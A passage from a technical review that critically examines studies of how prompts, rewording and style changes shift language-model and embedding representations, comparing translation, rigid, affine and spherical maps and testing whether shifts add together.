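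They measured it with two scores. One ranks all pairs of items by distance and correlates the ranking with an ideal one, in which items with the same emotion are close and all others far apart. The other is the silhouette score. For each story, let p be its average distance to stories with the same emotion and q its average distance to those of the nearest other emotion. The score is

(q − p) / max(p, q),

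which approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative if a story lies closer to another group than to its own.

A translation adds the same vector to both stories in a pair, so the distance between them stays the same and neither score changes. The rigid map multiplies every distance by c, so the ranking stays the same, and c cancels in the silhouette score. Neither map can therefore alter how the stories are grouped, however much of the change it explains.

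Rescaling the axes can regroup stories by emotion instead of topic. Suppose four stories lie on a plane, with topic along one axis and emotion along the other. The thesis stories are at (2, 1) if joyful and (2, −1) if sad, and the airport stories are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Stories on the same topic are 2 apart, stories with the same emotion are 4 apart, and the silhouette score for emotion is −0.19. If we halve the topic coordinate and double the emotion coordinate, stories on the same topic are 4 apart, stories with the same emotion are 2 apart, and the score rises to 0.53.

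In the experiments, axis scaling improved both scores somewhat. The affine map brought a much larger gain and was the first to come close to the grouping under the target question. The neural network did best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis scaling. A translation can therefore account for most of the movement without explaining any of the regrouping, as in the halving example in the section on measurement.

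Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that mixing across dimensions may be a key part of how prompts reorganise representations, but the comparison behind this depends on the coordinate axes. Suppose the four-story example is rotated by 45 degrees, so that each entry of a vector holds equal parts of topic and emotion. The operation is still a stretch along emotion and a squeeze along topic, and the affine map still fits perfectly. The axis-scaled procedure, however, now multiplies both entries by 0.8 and doesn't regroup the stories. The affine map may therefore fit better because topic and emotion don't line up with single entries of the vector, which nobody would expect them to do.

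A rigid map may be enough for tasks that don't require regrouping. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other numerical tasks. After the best rigid alignment, the arrangements of the nine numbers in different tasks differed by about 0.010 on average, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. The number sentences in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's collection extend this design.

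In Qwen2.5-Math, the vectors for most pairs of tasks occupied largely separate sets of directions. The main directions of one task typically captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Yet the best-matching linear combinations from two tasks usually had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. Sentences about odd and even numbers or about primes matched the others less well. Those properties group 3 with 5 and separate it from 4, so some distances between numbers have to change. Hu and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining difference is nonlinear, but nine numbers with a few sentences for each provide little evidence about that.

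### Replacing the state in a running model

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then inserted the maps' predictions into the running models and compared the answers with those from the reference run, which receives the true state for the new question. They tested only moves to an open question this way.

When one open question replaced another, the translation alone changed the answers substantially, averaged over models and collections. Each less constrained map brought relevance and accuracy closer to the reference. The translation shifts every representation by the same vector, so it doesn't regroup them, but it can still change the answers because the remaining layers are nonlinear and have access to the text or image. For example, the same shift towards "give a number" can produce a different number for each picture.

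The researchers' published examples show where this stops working. They intervened at layer 22 of 28 in LLaVA-OneVision to move the model from another question to "How many people are in this image?". The table gives the answers for seven photographs when the starting question was either "Are there people in this image?" or "What is the capital of France?".

| Reference | People question, translation | People question, affine | Capital question, rigid | Capital question, affine |
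|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | no | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Adding one fixed vector was enough to get the right number for four of the five photographs with people in them when the starting question was about people. When the starting question was about France, adding a fixed vector repeatedly turned "Paris" into "two", which was the right kind of answer but had almost no connection to the photograph. A rigid map from the France question recovered the counts 5, 4 and 1.

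Both maps can be undone, so they keep everything that the old state contained about the picture. The difference must come from what the later layers can do with the result. The rotation may have moved information about the picture into directions from which those layers compute a count, or it may have helped them retrieve that information from the image by attention. Seven photographs are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they suggest that a translation works better between questions that require similar information.

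The translation was less effective on Qwen3-VL. At layer 27 of 36, it changed "Yes, there are people in this image" to "Based on the image provided, yes, there are people in this image" or something similar, and it produced no count in any of the five examples. The rigid map produced a count in two of them, axis scaling in three and the affine map in all five.

### New wordings and new texts

The researchers ran their test with three rewordings of the target question on a language model, Llama, and a vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision. When the question changed from topic to emotion in Llama, maps fitted to the rewordings did almost as well as maps fitted to the original question in all but the earliest layers. When it changed from scene to artistic style in LLaVA-OneVision, the maps fitted to the rewordings did about as well mainly in the deeper layers, so the wording affects the earlier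 layers more.

The maps transferred less completely to new material. Maps fitted on one collection still explained a substantial share of the change in another, but the contributions of the five maps differed. In Llama, the largest loss occurred when maps fitted on emotional stories were applied to passages in different styles. The share explained by translation fell markedly in the deeper layers, and the shares for the affine map and the unexplained remainder grew to make up most of the difference. Maps fitted on the passages in different styles transferred better to the emotional stories.

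The change from a translation to an affine map is what we would expect if the shift depends on the text. For a collection whose average state is m, an affine map predicts an average shift of (M − I)m + b, which can vary with the collection, whereas a translation always predicts b. This matters more for the claim about every prompt than the scores within one collection do, because the average shift for stories differs slightly from the average shift for factual passages, and a map that takes the base state into account can predict part of that difference.

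### How much the affine fit establishes

In Llama, the affine matrix has 16.8 million entries, while the 1,536 emotional stories in a training set supply only 6.3 million numbers. The held-out stories are also similar to the training stories. The collection has 30 stories for each of 64 combinations of emotion and topic, and each of its five parts has a similar mix of categories. A held-out story about a sad thesis defence therefore probably has around two dozen closely related stories in the training set.

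A matrix this large could learn a separate answer for each of the 64 combinations and place new stories well by sending each group to the right region. One could check whether it has learned a general rule by fitting it on seven emotions and testing it on the eighth. The paper's closest test is the transfer between collections, where performance was uneven.

The behavioural test doesn't remove this worry. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, studied model stitching, in which a fitted map connects the early part of one network to the late part of another. They managed to stitch even clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. If the inputs fall into groups, a flexible map can apparently send each group to an output that the later layers can classify. Correct answers after an intervention therefore don't show that the map reproduces the model's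 own way of getting from topic to emotion.

A good affine fit shows that the topic state already contains information about emotion in a form that a matrix can extract. This may be common. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) observes that general-purpose text embeddings contain the information needed to follow an instruction but don't prioritize it. Its method uses labels derived from a new instruction to regroup existing embeddings, without running the texts through the embedding model again. Such a transformation works whether or not any model performs the same operation internally.

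The direction of the fit also matters. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that one set of representations often predicts another well when the reverse prediction fails, because the second set has lost information. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted only one direction for each pair. A map from emotion states back to topic states would show whether asking about emotion removes the topic or only gives it less weight. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also don't report how well the average emotion state would predict each story's emotion state, so it isn't clear how much the translation's success depends on distinguishing between stories.

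Their finding that a nonlinear map adds little is weaker than it sounds, because the network they used can't represent every affine map. With 512 hidden units, its predictions can vary along at most 512 dimensions, whereas the affine map's can vary along up to 1,535. In Llama, the network has about 4.2 million weights, a quarter as many as the affine map's matrix. The researchers call the network's contribution a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could explain. A very flexible network, however, could find a relationship even where the model has learned none. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that unrestricted nonlinear maps reached over 80% on an intervention test in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

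The regrouping scores may also favour fitted maps slightly. Least squares predicts the average emotion state for stories with similar topic states and leaves out the variation it can't predict. Predicted emotion states may therefore form tighter groups than real ones, which would raise the silhouette score.

The restriction to one layer also matters. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-2 models pairs of instructions for the same input, such as to give the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. They copied the states at the instruction's last token into a run in which a filler token replaced the instruction. Inserting the states of two layers together improved the rank of the correct answer by more than the sum of the improvements from inserting each layer's states alone. When the question was whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 worked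 well together but much less well alone.

Intervening at one layer can thus underestimate what a map would achieve if applied throughout the network. This doesn't contradict the affine version of the claim, which is about how the vectors at a given layer are related. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured how later computation responds to those vectors, and that response can be nonlinear even if every shift is the same.

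The restriction to one token matters less when the answer is a count or the name of an emotion, because the model produces it almost immediately after the last input token. It would matter more for a long reply in French. To imitate a written instruction, Heyman and Vandeputte had to vary the strength over the course of the answer.

A change of question also differs from "answer in French" because the model must extract a different fact from the text, so texts that were grouped together may have to be separated. A request for French or markdown leaves the content of the answer mostly unchanged, so there is less need to regroup the prompts. Shifting every prompt's representation by the same vector might therefore work better for language and format than it did here, though this appears to be untested.

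### Prompts that leave the embeddings no better for the task

An earlier study casts doubt on the idea that prompts reorganise a model's representations of text to suit the task. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, expected a relevant prompt to make task-relevant information easier to read from a text's vector. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on eight datasets covering toxicity, sentiment, topic and logical inference. They wrote five prompts for each of the four tasks and added five made of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?". They trained linear probes to predict the labels from the vectors.

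The prompts changed the probes' scores, but a prompt's relevance to the task didn't predict how. For toxic comments, probes using the average of BERT's last-layer token vectors scored 60.7 without a prompt, 61.6 with either toxicity or sentiment prompts, and 61.1 with random words. In GPT-2, every kind of prompt lowered the score on the same comments. For film reviews, probes on RoBERTa's last layer were 90.5% accurate with sentiment prompts, about the same as with random words and slightly below the 90.7% without a prompt.

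Linear probes are a poor instrument for detecting the changes that Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe. Suppose that a probe computes w·h + a from the original vector, and that a prompt changes h to Mh + b, where M is invertible. A new probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives

w′·(Mh + b) = w·h + w′·b,

and a change in the constant a absorbs the last term. The new probe can therefore separate the classes exactly as well as the old one, however much M has stretched or squeezed the arrangement. Only the penalty on large weights during training could make a difference. A prompt could move all joyful stories together and leave the probe's score where it was.

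Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy encountered the simplest case of this when they averaged one vector for the text with another for the prompt template. Averaging halves every text vector and adds a constant, and the probe's scores in BERT's last layer stayed between 60.47 and 60.49 for all prompts. They concluded that a prompt has to act by changing how the model processes the text's own tokens.

Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with regrouping. It scores how well clusters of the texts, formed at many levels of detail, match the labels, so it does depend on distances. Relevant prompts again had no consistent advantage, except for a tiny one on the film reviews. For toxic comments in BERT's last layer, the score was 96.8 with no prompt, 96.7 with toxicity prompts and 96.5 with random words.

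The choice of vector may explain the disagreement. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy mostly averaged over all tokens, most of which belong to the text, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte used only the position where the model is about to answer. Model size may also matter, since the older models have only a few hundred million parameters. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) studied larger left-to-right models and found that prompting changes how separable the classes are, and that the change depends on the kind of prompt. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy suggest that their models may also have needed instruction training. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cheng and Kriegeskorte report regrouping in all their models, including OPT-2.7B, which also lacks instruction training.

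## Rewriting a sentence in another form or style

A writer can rewrite "Send me the report by Friday" to make it polite, negative or conditional. Most of the evidence on such rewriting comes from embedding models, which don't generate text. Researchers can measure how rewriting shifts these models' representations, but they can't check the shifts by steering a model and reading its output.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Steering Embedding Models with Geometric Rotation*, studied three changes to a sentence: negation, which reverses its claim; conditionality, which makes the claim depend on a condition; and politeness, which raises its formality or deference. They had GPT-4.5 write 1,000 pairs of base and rewritten sentences for each change in each of seven languages: English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. They then turned the sentences into vectors with three models: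 OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (3,072 entries per vector), bge-m3 (1,024) and multilingual BERT, or mBERT (768).

The rewriting prompts varied how each change was expressed, for example by using different negation particles or politeness strategies, so the shifts don't all come from one added word. The polite versions are probably also longer than the base sentences, because the prompt for base sentences asked for terse, blunt wording. Making a sentence like "The shop opens at nine" conditional also requires adding a condition, so the added content differs from sentence to sentence.

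### One rule on a sphere

Freenor and Alvarez treat every sentence vector as having length 1, which places all sentences on a sphere. A plain translation is awkward there. If n is the vector of a base sentence and both n and n + b have length 1, then

2n·b + |b|² = 0.

Adding the same b to every sentence keeps them all on the sphere only if they all have the same component along b.

Their method, Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), replaces straight lines with arcs. Let v be the vector of the rewritten sentence. The shift becomes an arrow, written logₙ(v), that touches the sphere at n and points along the shortest arc to v. Its length is the length of that arc. Arrows at different points lie in different planes, so RISE brings them to one place before averaging:

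1. For each pair, take a rotation or reflection R(n) that moves n to a fixed reference vector e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), and apply it to the arrow.
2. Average the resulting arrows over all M training pairs to get p = (1/M) Σ R(nᵢ) log(vᵢ), with each arrow taken at its own nᵢ.
3. For a new sentence n, undo R(n) on p, which gives an arrow at n, and follow it along the sphere.

The prediction is

v* = cos(|p|) n + sin(|p|) R(n)ᵀp / |p|.

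The direction R(n)ᵀp depends on the base sentence. Suppose there are three dimensions, p = (0, 0.5, 0), and R(n) is the reflection that swaps n with e₁, one of the options Freenor and Alvarez recommend. For the base sentence (0, 0, 1), the reflection leaves p unchanged, and the sentence moves towards (0, 1, 0). For the base sentence (0, 1, 0), the reflection turns p into (0.5, 0, 0), and the sentence moves towards (1, 0, 0). These directions are at right angles, so RISE applies the same rule to every sentence but doesn't shift them all by the same vector.

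In a real embedding model the dependence on n may be slight. For the reflection,

R(n)ᵀp = p − (p·n)(n − e₁)/(1 − n₁),

where n₁ is the first entry of n. If p is nearly perpendicular to n, as unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions usually are, the last term almost vanishes and every sentence moves along p. The prediction is then cos(|p|) n plus a constant vector. This is an affine map that shrinks every vector by the same factor and then translates it. A good score for RISE could therefore be evidence for something close to a translation, although Freenor and Alvarez present it as evidence for rotation.

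### Scores without the unchanged sentence

Freenor and Alvarez fitted p in one language and used it to predict held-out rewritten sentences in all seven. They scored the predictions by the average cosine between the predicted vector v* and the true vector v, which was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. They describe these as averages over all their models, but the three numbers match their detailed tables only if mBERT is left out. With mBERT, the averages are about 0.77, 0.76 and 0.73.

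None of their comparisons reports the identity baseline, which here is the cosine between the base sentence n and v. For vectors of length 1, |a − b|² = 2 − 2cos(a, b), so that one missing number would be enough to find the explained share:

R² = 1 − (1 − average cos(v*, v)) / (1 − average cos(n, v)).

The table applies this to the published negation score.

| Average cosine of the unchanged sentence with its negation | Explained share implied by 0.788 |
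|---|---|
| 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.80 | −6% |
| 0.85 | −41% |

RISE could therefore explain more than half of the change, or do worse than using the original sentence unchanged. A high baseline is plausible. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compared sentences that differed by one replaced word or an added negation, and found them closer together than expected, perhaps because they share most of their words.

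RISE scored 0.93–0.96 on BLiMP, an English dataset that pairs each grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one. It scored 0.62–0.74 on SICK, which pairs English sentences whose meanings may agree, conflict or be unrelated. Freenor and Alvarez infer that RISE captures grammatical changes better than changes of meaning. But BLiMP covers many kinds of grammatical error, and there is little reason to expect one shift to produce them all. Its sentence pairs are nearly identical, so leaving the sentence unchanged would probably score very high too.

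The baseline that Freenor and Alvarez do report uses random arrows of the same length as p. In their tables, RISE beats this baseline by a factor of roughly 13 to 25 across languages, but these ratios seem to mix two scores. A random arrow is nearly perpendicular to the target, so its prediction should have a cosine of about cos(|p|) × cos(n, v) with the target. If both factors were 0.8, that would be 0.64, but the random values in the tables are between 0.03 and 0.06, the same for all three models. These values appear beside a different score, "normalized improvement", for which the paper gives no formula.

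This probably also explains the surprising report that RISE works better across languages than within English, with ratios of 19.0 and 6.3 for OpenAI's model. The numerator is a cosine in the cross-language ratio but a normalized improvement in the English one. In the full table of language pairs, which uses only cosines, the same-language score is higher for every model and every change.

If normalized improvement means the share of the gap between the unchanged sentence and the target that RISE closes, it is the more informative score. Within English it averages 0.57 for conditionality, 0.41 for negation and 0.31 for politeness. For negation, OpenAI's model scores highest of the three models on cosine but lowest on normalized improvement, at 0.21, which could happen if it already places a sentence and its negation close together. This definition of normalized improvement is uncertain, because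 under it a random arrow should move the prediction away from the target and score below zero. Still, p scores at least five times as high as random arrows on the same measure, so the shifts very likely have some direction in common.

### A mean difference and a single rotation

Freenor and Alvarez added two simpler methods at their reviewers' request. One, the mean difference, averages the arrows without first moving them to a common reference, so it is the counterpart of a translation on the sphere. The other uses the Procrustes method to fit a single rotation to all the pairs.

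| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Generated pairs, across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Single fitted rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE scores 0.97 on BLiMP and 0.84 on SICK in this table, but no model exceeded 0.96 on BLiMP or 0.74 on SICK in the earlier results. Averaging those results couldn't produce the higher scores, so the comparison must have used different pairs, a different procedure or a different score. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and only comparisons between rows of this table are safe.

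The mean difference does about as well as RISE, as expected from the formula for R(n)ᵀp if p is nearly perpendicular to the base sentences. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a direction that turns with each sentence. Freenor and Alvarez instead conclude that methods that account for the sphere's geometry do better than linear ones, and they count the mean difference as a spherical method. But they note that for small angles, their average is nearly the same as the ordinary average of the points rescaled to length 1.

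The poor result for the single rotation should be interpreted with care, because rotations and translations can describe the same data. In *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019), Ethayarajh showed that, given a translation vector for gender, one can find a rotation and reflection that takes "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman". Having too many free parameters seems a likelier cause of the poor result than Freenor and Alvarez's explanation, which is that a single rotation is too rigid to carry over between languages. A rotation in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million free parameters. If it was fitted to 800 of the 1,000 pairs, more than 2,000 directions would be left undetermined, and the usual algorithm fills those in arbitrarily. Much of the vector for a sentence in another language may lie in those directions, and the fitted rotation would scramble that part.

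Leaving every vector unchanged is a rotation by zero degrees, so the fit could have chosen it. If the unchanged sentences would have scored above 0.62, the fitted rotation did worse than no rotation, which is a sign of overfitting. As with the affine map, a fairer test would penalise the fit for differing from the identity.

### Transfer between languages and models

A vector fitted in one language scored 77% to 95% as high in the other languages as in its own. The lowest percentage was for politeness in mBERT. The scores are cosine similarities, so part of each may come from the original sentence rather than the vector.

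Freenor and Alvarez also rotated the rewritten sentences to the common reference and averaged them for each language. The averages had cosines above 0.95 between languages for negation and above 0.87 for politeness. This sounds like strong agreement, but each rotated sentence lies near e₁ simply because it resembles its base sentence. If that resemblance is a cosine of 0.8, each language's average is 0.8e₁ plus a perpendicular part no longer than 0.6. With completely unrelated perpendicular parts, the cosine between two languages would still be at least

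0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.64,

and it would approach 1 if the shifts within each language cancelled out. Total disagreement among the shifts would therefore give the best score.

In another test, Freenor and Alvarez transferred p from OpenAI's model to bge-m3 using a fitted map between the two spaces. The scores were 0.80–0.82 in English, about 0.70–0.75 in most other languages and 0.63–0.66 in Zulu. The gap between languages was similar for all three changes, and they attribute it to English-heavy training data. Because the scores vary with the language but hardly with the type of change, they may mostly measure how close bge-m3 places a sentence to its rewritten version in each language.

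Even a real shared shift could have a simple cause. According to Freenor and Alvarez, OpenAI's model averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens. If h is the average over k tokens and someone adds one token with vector t, the shift is

(kh + t)/(k + 1) − h = (t − h)/(k + 1).

In a model that only averages word vectors, adding "not" to any nine-token sentence would move its representation a tenth of the way towards the vector for "not". This is an affine rule, and it would hold even though averaging does not capture the meaning of negation. Real token vectors depend on their context, so the calculation is only approximate, but running RISE on plain averages of word vectors would show how much of the agreement comes from vocabulary.

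### Literary style

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, looked for style in the last-token states of Llama 3.2 1B. They cut novels into passages of up to 128 tokens and trained classifiers to identify which novel each passage came from. A linear classifier distinguished George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy in the deeper layers when the passages were long enough. A small neural network identified the source of passages from 13 books with 75% accuracy.

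Its mistakes suggest that authorship matters. The table shows how often it confused a book with another by the same author and how often it confused a book with those by other authors.

| Author | Same author | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |

Subject matter may account for part of the pattern, however. Austen's novels share a social world as well as a style, while *Moby-Dick* and *Pierre*, which the classifier rarely confused, have very different subjects. To control for subject matter, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six topics. A linear classifier could tell the two models' texts apart, which makes it less likely that topic alone explains the pattern. Passages from one generated story share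 names and events, so a stricter control would train the classifier on some of the topics and test it on the others.

When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each passage, a linear classifier still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97% accuracy, so it doesn't seem to need word order. What they call style is therefore largely the author's choice of words.

None of this shows that a change of style shifts every passage in the same direction. The Eliot and Woolf passages have different content, so there is no base passage to subtract. A probe can succeed even if each passage would cross the boundary in its own direction when rewritten in the other author's style.

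In one test that comes closer, they took French novels by Flaubert and Hugo and their English translations, and computed the difference between the two authors' average states in each language. The French and English differences had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5, far above chance for vectors with 2,048 entries. A classifier trained on the French texts was 79% accurate on them and 82% accurate on the English ones, compared with 63–65% when they applied it to pairs involving Zola. Translation thus preserves some of the contrast between two novels, but it preserves plot and characters as well as style.

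Different translations of the Bible word the same verses in different styles. Kong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Style Extraction on Text Embeddings Using VAE and Parallel Dataset*, assumed that an embedding is the sum of a content vector and a style vector. For each verse, they subtracted the embedding of the American Standard Version from that of the King James Version, so that the content would cancel. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on these differences. If the network had learned the style of the American Standard Version, it should reconstruct differences involving other translations less well.

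The network distinguished the Coverdale Bible most easily and usually had the most trouble with the Geneva Bible. It separated the translations best when it compressed each shift to between 32 and 128 numbers. If every verse had the same shift, the network could output that shift without any numbers about the individual verse. This is some evidence that the shifts vary a good deal, but Kong and colleagues chose the network that best distinguished translations, not the smallest one that could reconstruct the shifts.

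*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared texts by three authors with rewritings by language models. It found that the embeddings were only weakly to moderately sensitive to style, and that the features that survived depended on both the author and the model. Rewriting a text "in the style of Flaubert" may therefore be a different transformation depending on which model does it.

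### Formal, casual and simpler wording

Formality and simplicity are closer to the changes people ask for in prompts. In *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) identified directions for formality and word complexity. Sarfati and colleagues cite this as evidence that some features of style lie along roughly straight axes, but finding such a direction doesn't show that rewriting shifts every text's representation in the same way.

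The main directions of variation among texts seem to depend on the type of vector. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) looked for these directions within sets of 30 varied texts. In a model's hidden states, it found axes such as formality and sarcasm. In ordinary text embeddings, the main directions mostly followed length and shared vocabulary. The politeness results might therefore partly reflect length, because the terse base sentences probably became longer. A control could lengthen the same sentences without making them more polite.

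*TokDrift* (2025) measured shifts at the last token of a generative model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It rewrote program code by fixed rules and subtracted the hidden states before the change from those after it. Fixed rules make cleaner pairs than a language model's paraphrases, since nothing else in the code changes. The study plots the shifts with t-SNE, which doesn't measure how much of the variance a common shift explains.

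For ordinary prose, the direction of rewriting affects the quality of the pairs. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) points out that an informal sentence may leave out information that the writer has to supply when making it formal, so the task isn't simply the reverse of making a formal sentence informal. Shifts from informal to formal would include these additions. The study's dataset avoids much of this problem by starting from a casual sentence and rewriting it in both directions.

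Those triples could be used to test the translation version. If formality is a single scale and every sentence moves along it the same way, the shift from casual to formal should point opposite to the shift from casual to informal, with a cosine near −1. A cosine near 0 would mean that "more formal" and "less formal" are separate changes. A positive cosine could come from something both rewritings share, such as the tendencies of the model that produced them.

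## Combining two transformations

If adding "answer in French" shifts the representation of every prompt by b, and adding "be concise" shifts it by c, then adding both to a prompt with representation h should give h + b + c. This follows from the translation version of the claim alone, because "every prompt" includes prompts that already contain "be concise".

### What each class of map predicts

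Translations add and commute, since h + b + c = h + c + b. Affine maps generally do neither. Let Mh + b be the map for "answer in French" and Nh + c the map for "be concise". Applying the French map first gives

N(Mh + b) + c = NMh + Nb + c,

and applying the concise map first gives

M(Nh + c) + b = MNh + Mc + b.

The first result minus the second is

(NM − MN)h + (N − I)b − (M − I)c.

The two orders agree for every h only if M and N commute and the constant terms match as well.

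To measure how far a real model departs from a simple sum, let F(x), C(x) and FC(x) be the prompt with the French instruction, the concise one and both. The interaction is the joint shift minus the two separate shifts, which simplifies to

e(x) = [h(FC(x)) − h(C(x))] − [h(F(x)) − h(x)].

The first bracket is the French shift of the concise prompt, and the second is the French shift of the plain prompt. The interaction is therefore zero exactly when the French instruction shifts both prompts by the same vector.

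For affine maps, the interaction is (M − I) times the concise shift if the concise map comes first, and (N − I) times the French shift if the French map comes first. A researcher who has fitted M on French pairs can predict the interaction before measuring any prompt that contains both instructions.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the length of the expected answer and the second represents its language. "Answer in French" adds (1, 4), because French answers are slightly longer, and "be concise" halves the first coordinate. The table shows how these instructions affect a base prompt at (6, 0).

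| Change | New position | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| French only | (7, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Concise only | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Sum of the two shifts | (4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Concise, then French | (4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| French, then concise | (3.5, 4) | (−2.5, 4) |

The interaction is zero when the maps are applied in one order and (−0.5, 0) in the other, where it is about 11% as long as the joint shift. A real prompt contains both instructions, so the order of the maps corresponds at most to the order of the sentences. If "Answer in French. Be concise." and the same sentences in reverse order give the same last-token state, but the fitted maps don't commute, then at least one map is inaccurate on prompts that already contain the other instruction.

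The relative size of the interaction can be misleading. If the French shift is ten times as long as the concise one, the French shift alone predicts the joint shift to within roughly 10%, so the sum has to be more accurate than that. An interaction can also come from something all instructions share. Suppose that having any instruction adds the same vector s, as Xie's results for language instructions suggested, and that the rest of each shift adds perfectly. The sum then counts s twice and the joint shift contains it once, so the interaction is −s. Giving every prompt two instructions avoids this, with a neutral one, such as "answer when ready", wherever the French or concise instruction is absent.

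### Log-probabilities under two changes at once

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compared a joint shift with the sum of two separate ones, although they didn't use hidden states. They took 10,000 prompts, each with a fixed response, from Tulu 3, a public collection of training examples for chat models. For each of 552 open-weight models, they computed the log-probability of every response y given its prompt x. Model i then has the vector

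ℓᵢ = (log pᵢ(y₁ | x₁), …, log pᵢ(y_N | x_N)), with N = 10,000.

The experiment was repeated with three changed versions of the prompts. One added "Let's think step by step." on a new line, one gave the whole prompt twice, and one gave it twice and then added the phrase. The responses stayed the same, so each shift is a list of how much the change to the prompt raised or lowered each response's log-probability.

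Write v(step), v(repeat) and v(both) for a model's three shifts. Oyama and colleagues score the sum by

|v(step) + v(repeat) − v(both)| / |v(both) + aᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the difference between model i's original vector and the average original vector of all the models. The median score was 0.062 and the mean 0.081. With 100 models and 5,000 pairs from each of two other collections, the medians were 0.083 and 0.061.

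The 6% and 8% errors are the length of the interaction divided by a length that reflects both the joint shift and aᵢ, which measures how unusual the model was before anyone changed its prompts. Suppose aᵢ has length 10 and the joint shift has length 1, at right angles to it. Predicting no shift would then give an error of 1/√101, or about 0.10. The published errors are small compared with the differences between models, but they may be much larger compared with the joint shift.

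A second result doesn't have this denominator. For each model, Oyama and colleagues averaged the change in log-probability over all the responses. Across models, the average change with both modifications correlated at 0.987 with the sum of the average changes with each one alone. This is strong evidence that the sum ranks the models correctly, but a correlation doesn't measure scale, and it would be exactly 1 even if the joint change were always half the sum.

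### Predicting task scores

The researchers also tested 485 of the models on five question-answering benchmarks with the same modifications. For each benchmark, they added the two separate score changes and correlated the sum with the change when both modifications were present. The correlations ranged from 0.837 to 0.923.

They then trained a ridge regression on 388 models to predict benchmark scores from the log-probability vectors, and tested it on the other 97. For each test model, they added the two separate shifts to the original vector and used the sum in place of the vector measured with both modifications. The predicted scores correlated with the true ones at 0.819 to 0.913 on four benchmarks, and at 0.418 on OpenBookQA.

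Most of that success could come from differences between the models, since a strong model scores well with or without the extra phrase. Predicting how much each score changes is a harder test. The table gives correlations on the held-out models when the regression used the measured vectors rather than additive approximations.

| Benchmark | Score, all four prompt versions | Change in score, both modifications |
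|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| PIQA | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The vectors therefore contain information about the effect of a modification, but on every benchmark they predict that effect less well than they predict the overall score.

### Additivity without a shared shift

In this study, each vector represents a model, and each coordinate corresponds to one prompt and its response. The regularity concerns how different models respond to the same modifications, so it doesn't show that a modification causes the same shift for different base prompts. Suppose that, in one model, adding the phrase lowers the log-probability of the response to the Messi prompt by 5 and raises that of the response to the Van Buren prompt by 1. Repetition raises them by 2 and 3, and both modifications together change them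 by −3 and +4. The separate changes add exactly for both prompts, even though the phrase lowers one log-probability and raises the other.

One could use the same table to compare prompts by giving each prompt a vector with 552 entries, one per model, and checking whether the phrase shifts all 10,000 vectors in the same way.

Log-probabilities also differ from hidden states in how they add. At the last layer, the log-probability of a token y is

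λ(x)·γ(y) − log Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(w)),

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. Even if two shifts of λ(x) added perfectly, the second term would cause an interaction, because it isn't linear in λ(x). In the other direction, additive log-probabilities would leave room for a large interaction in any part of the state that doesn't affect the fixed response.

Neither modification is a change of style or language, and Oyama and colleagues leave open whether the effects of other edits also add together. They also tested only one order, repeating the prompt and then adding the phrase. The reverse order would have produced a different text, with the phrase appearing twice.

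### Why small changes nearly always add and commute

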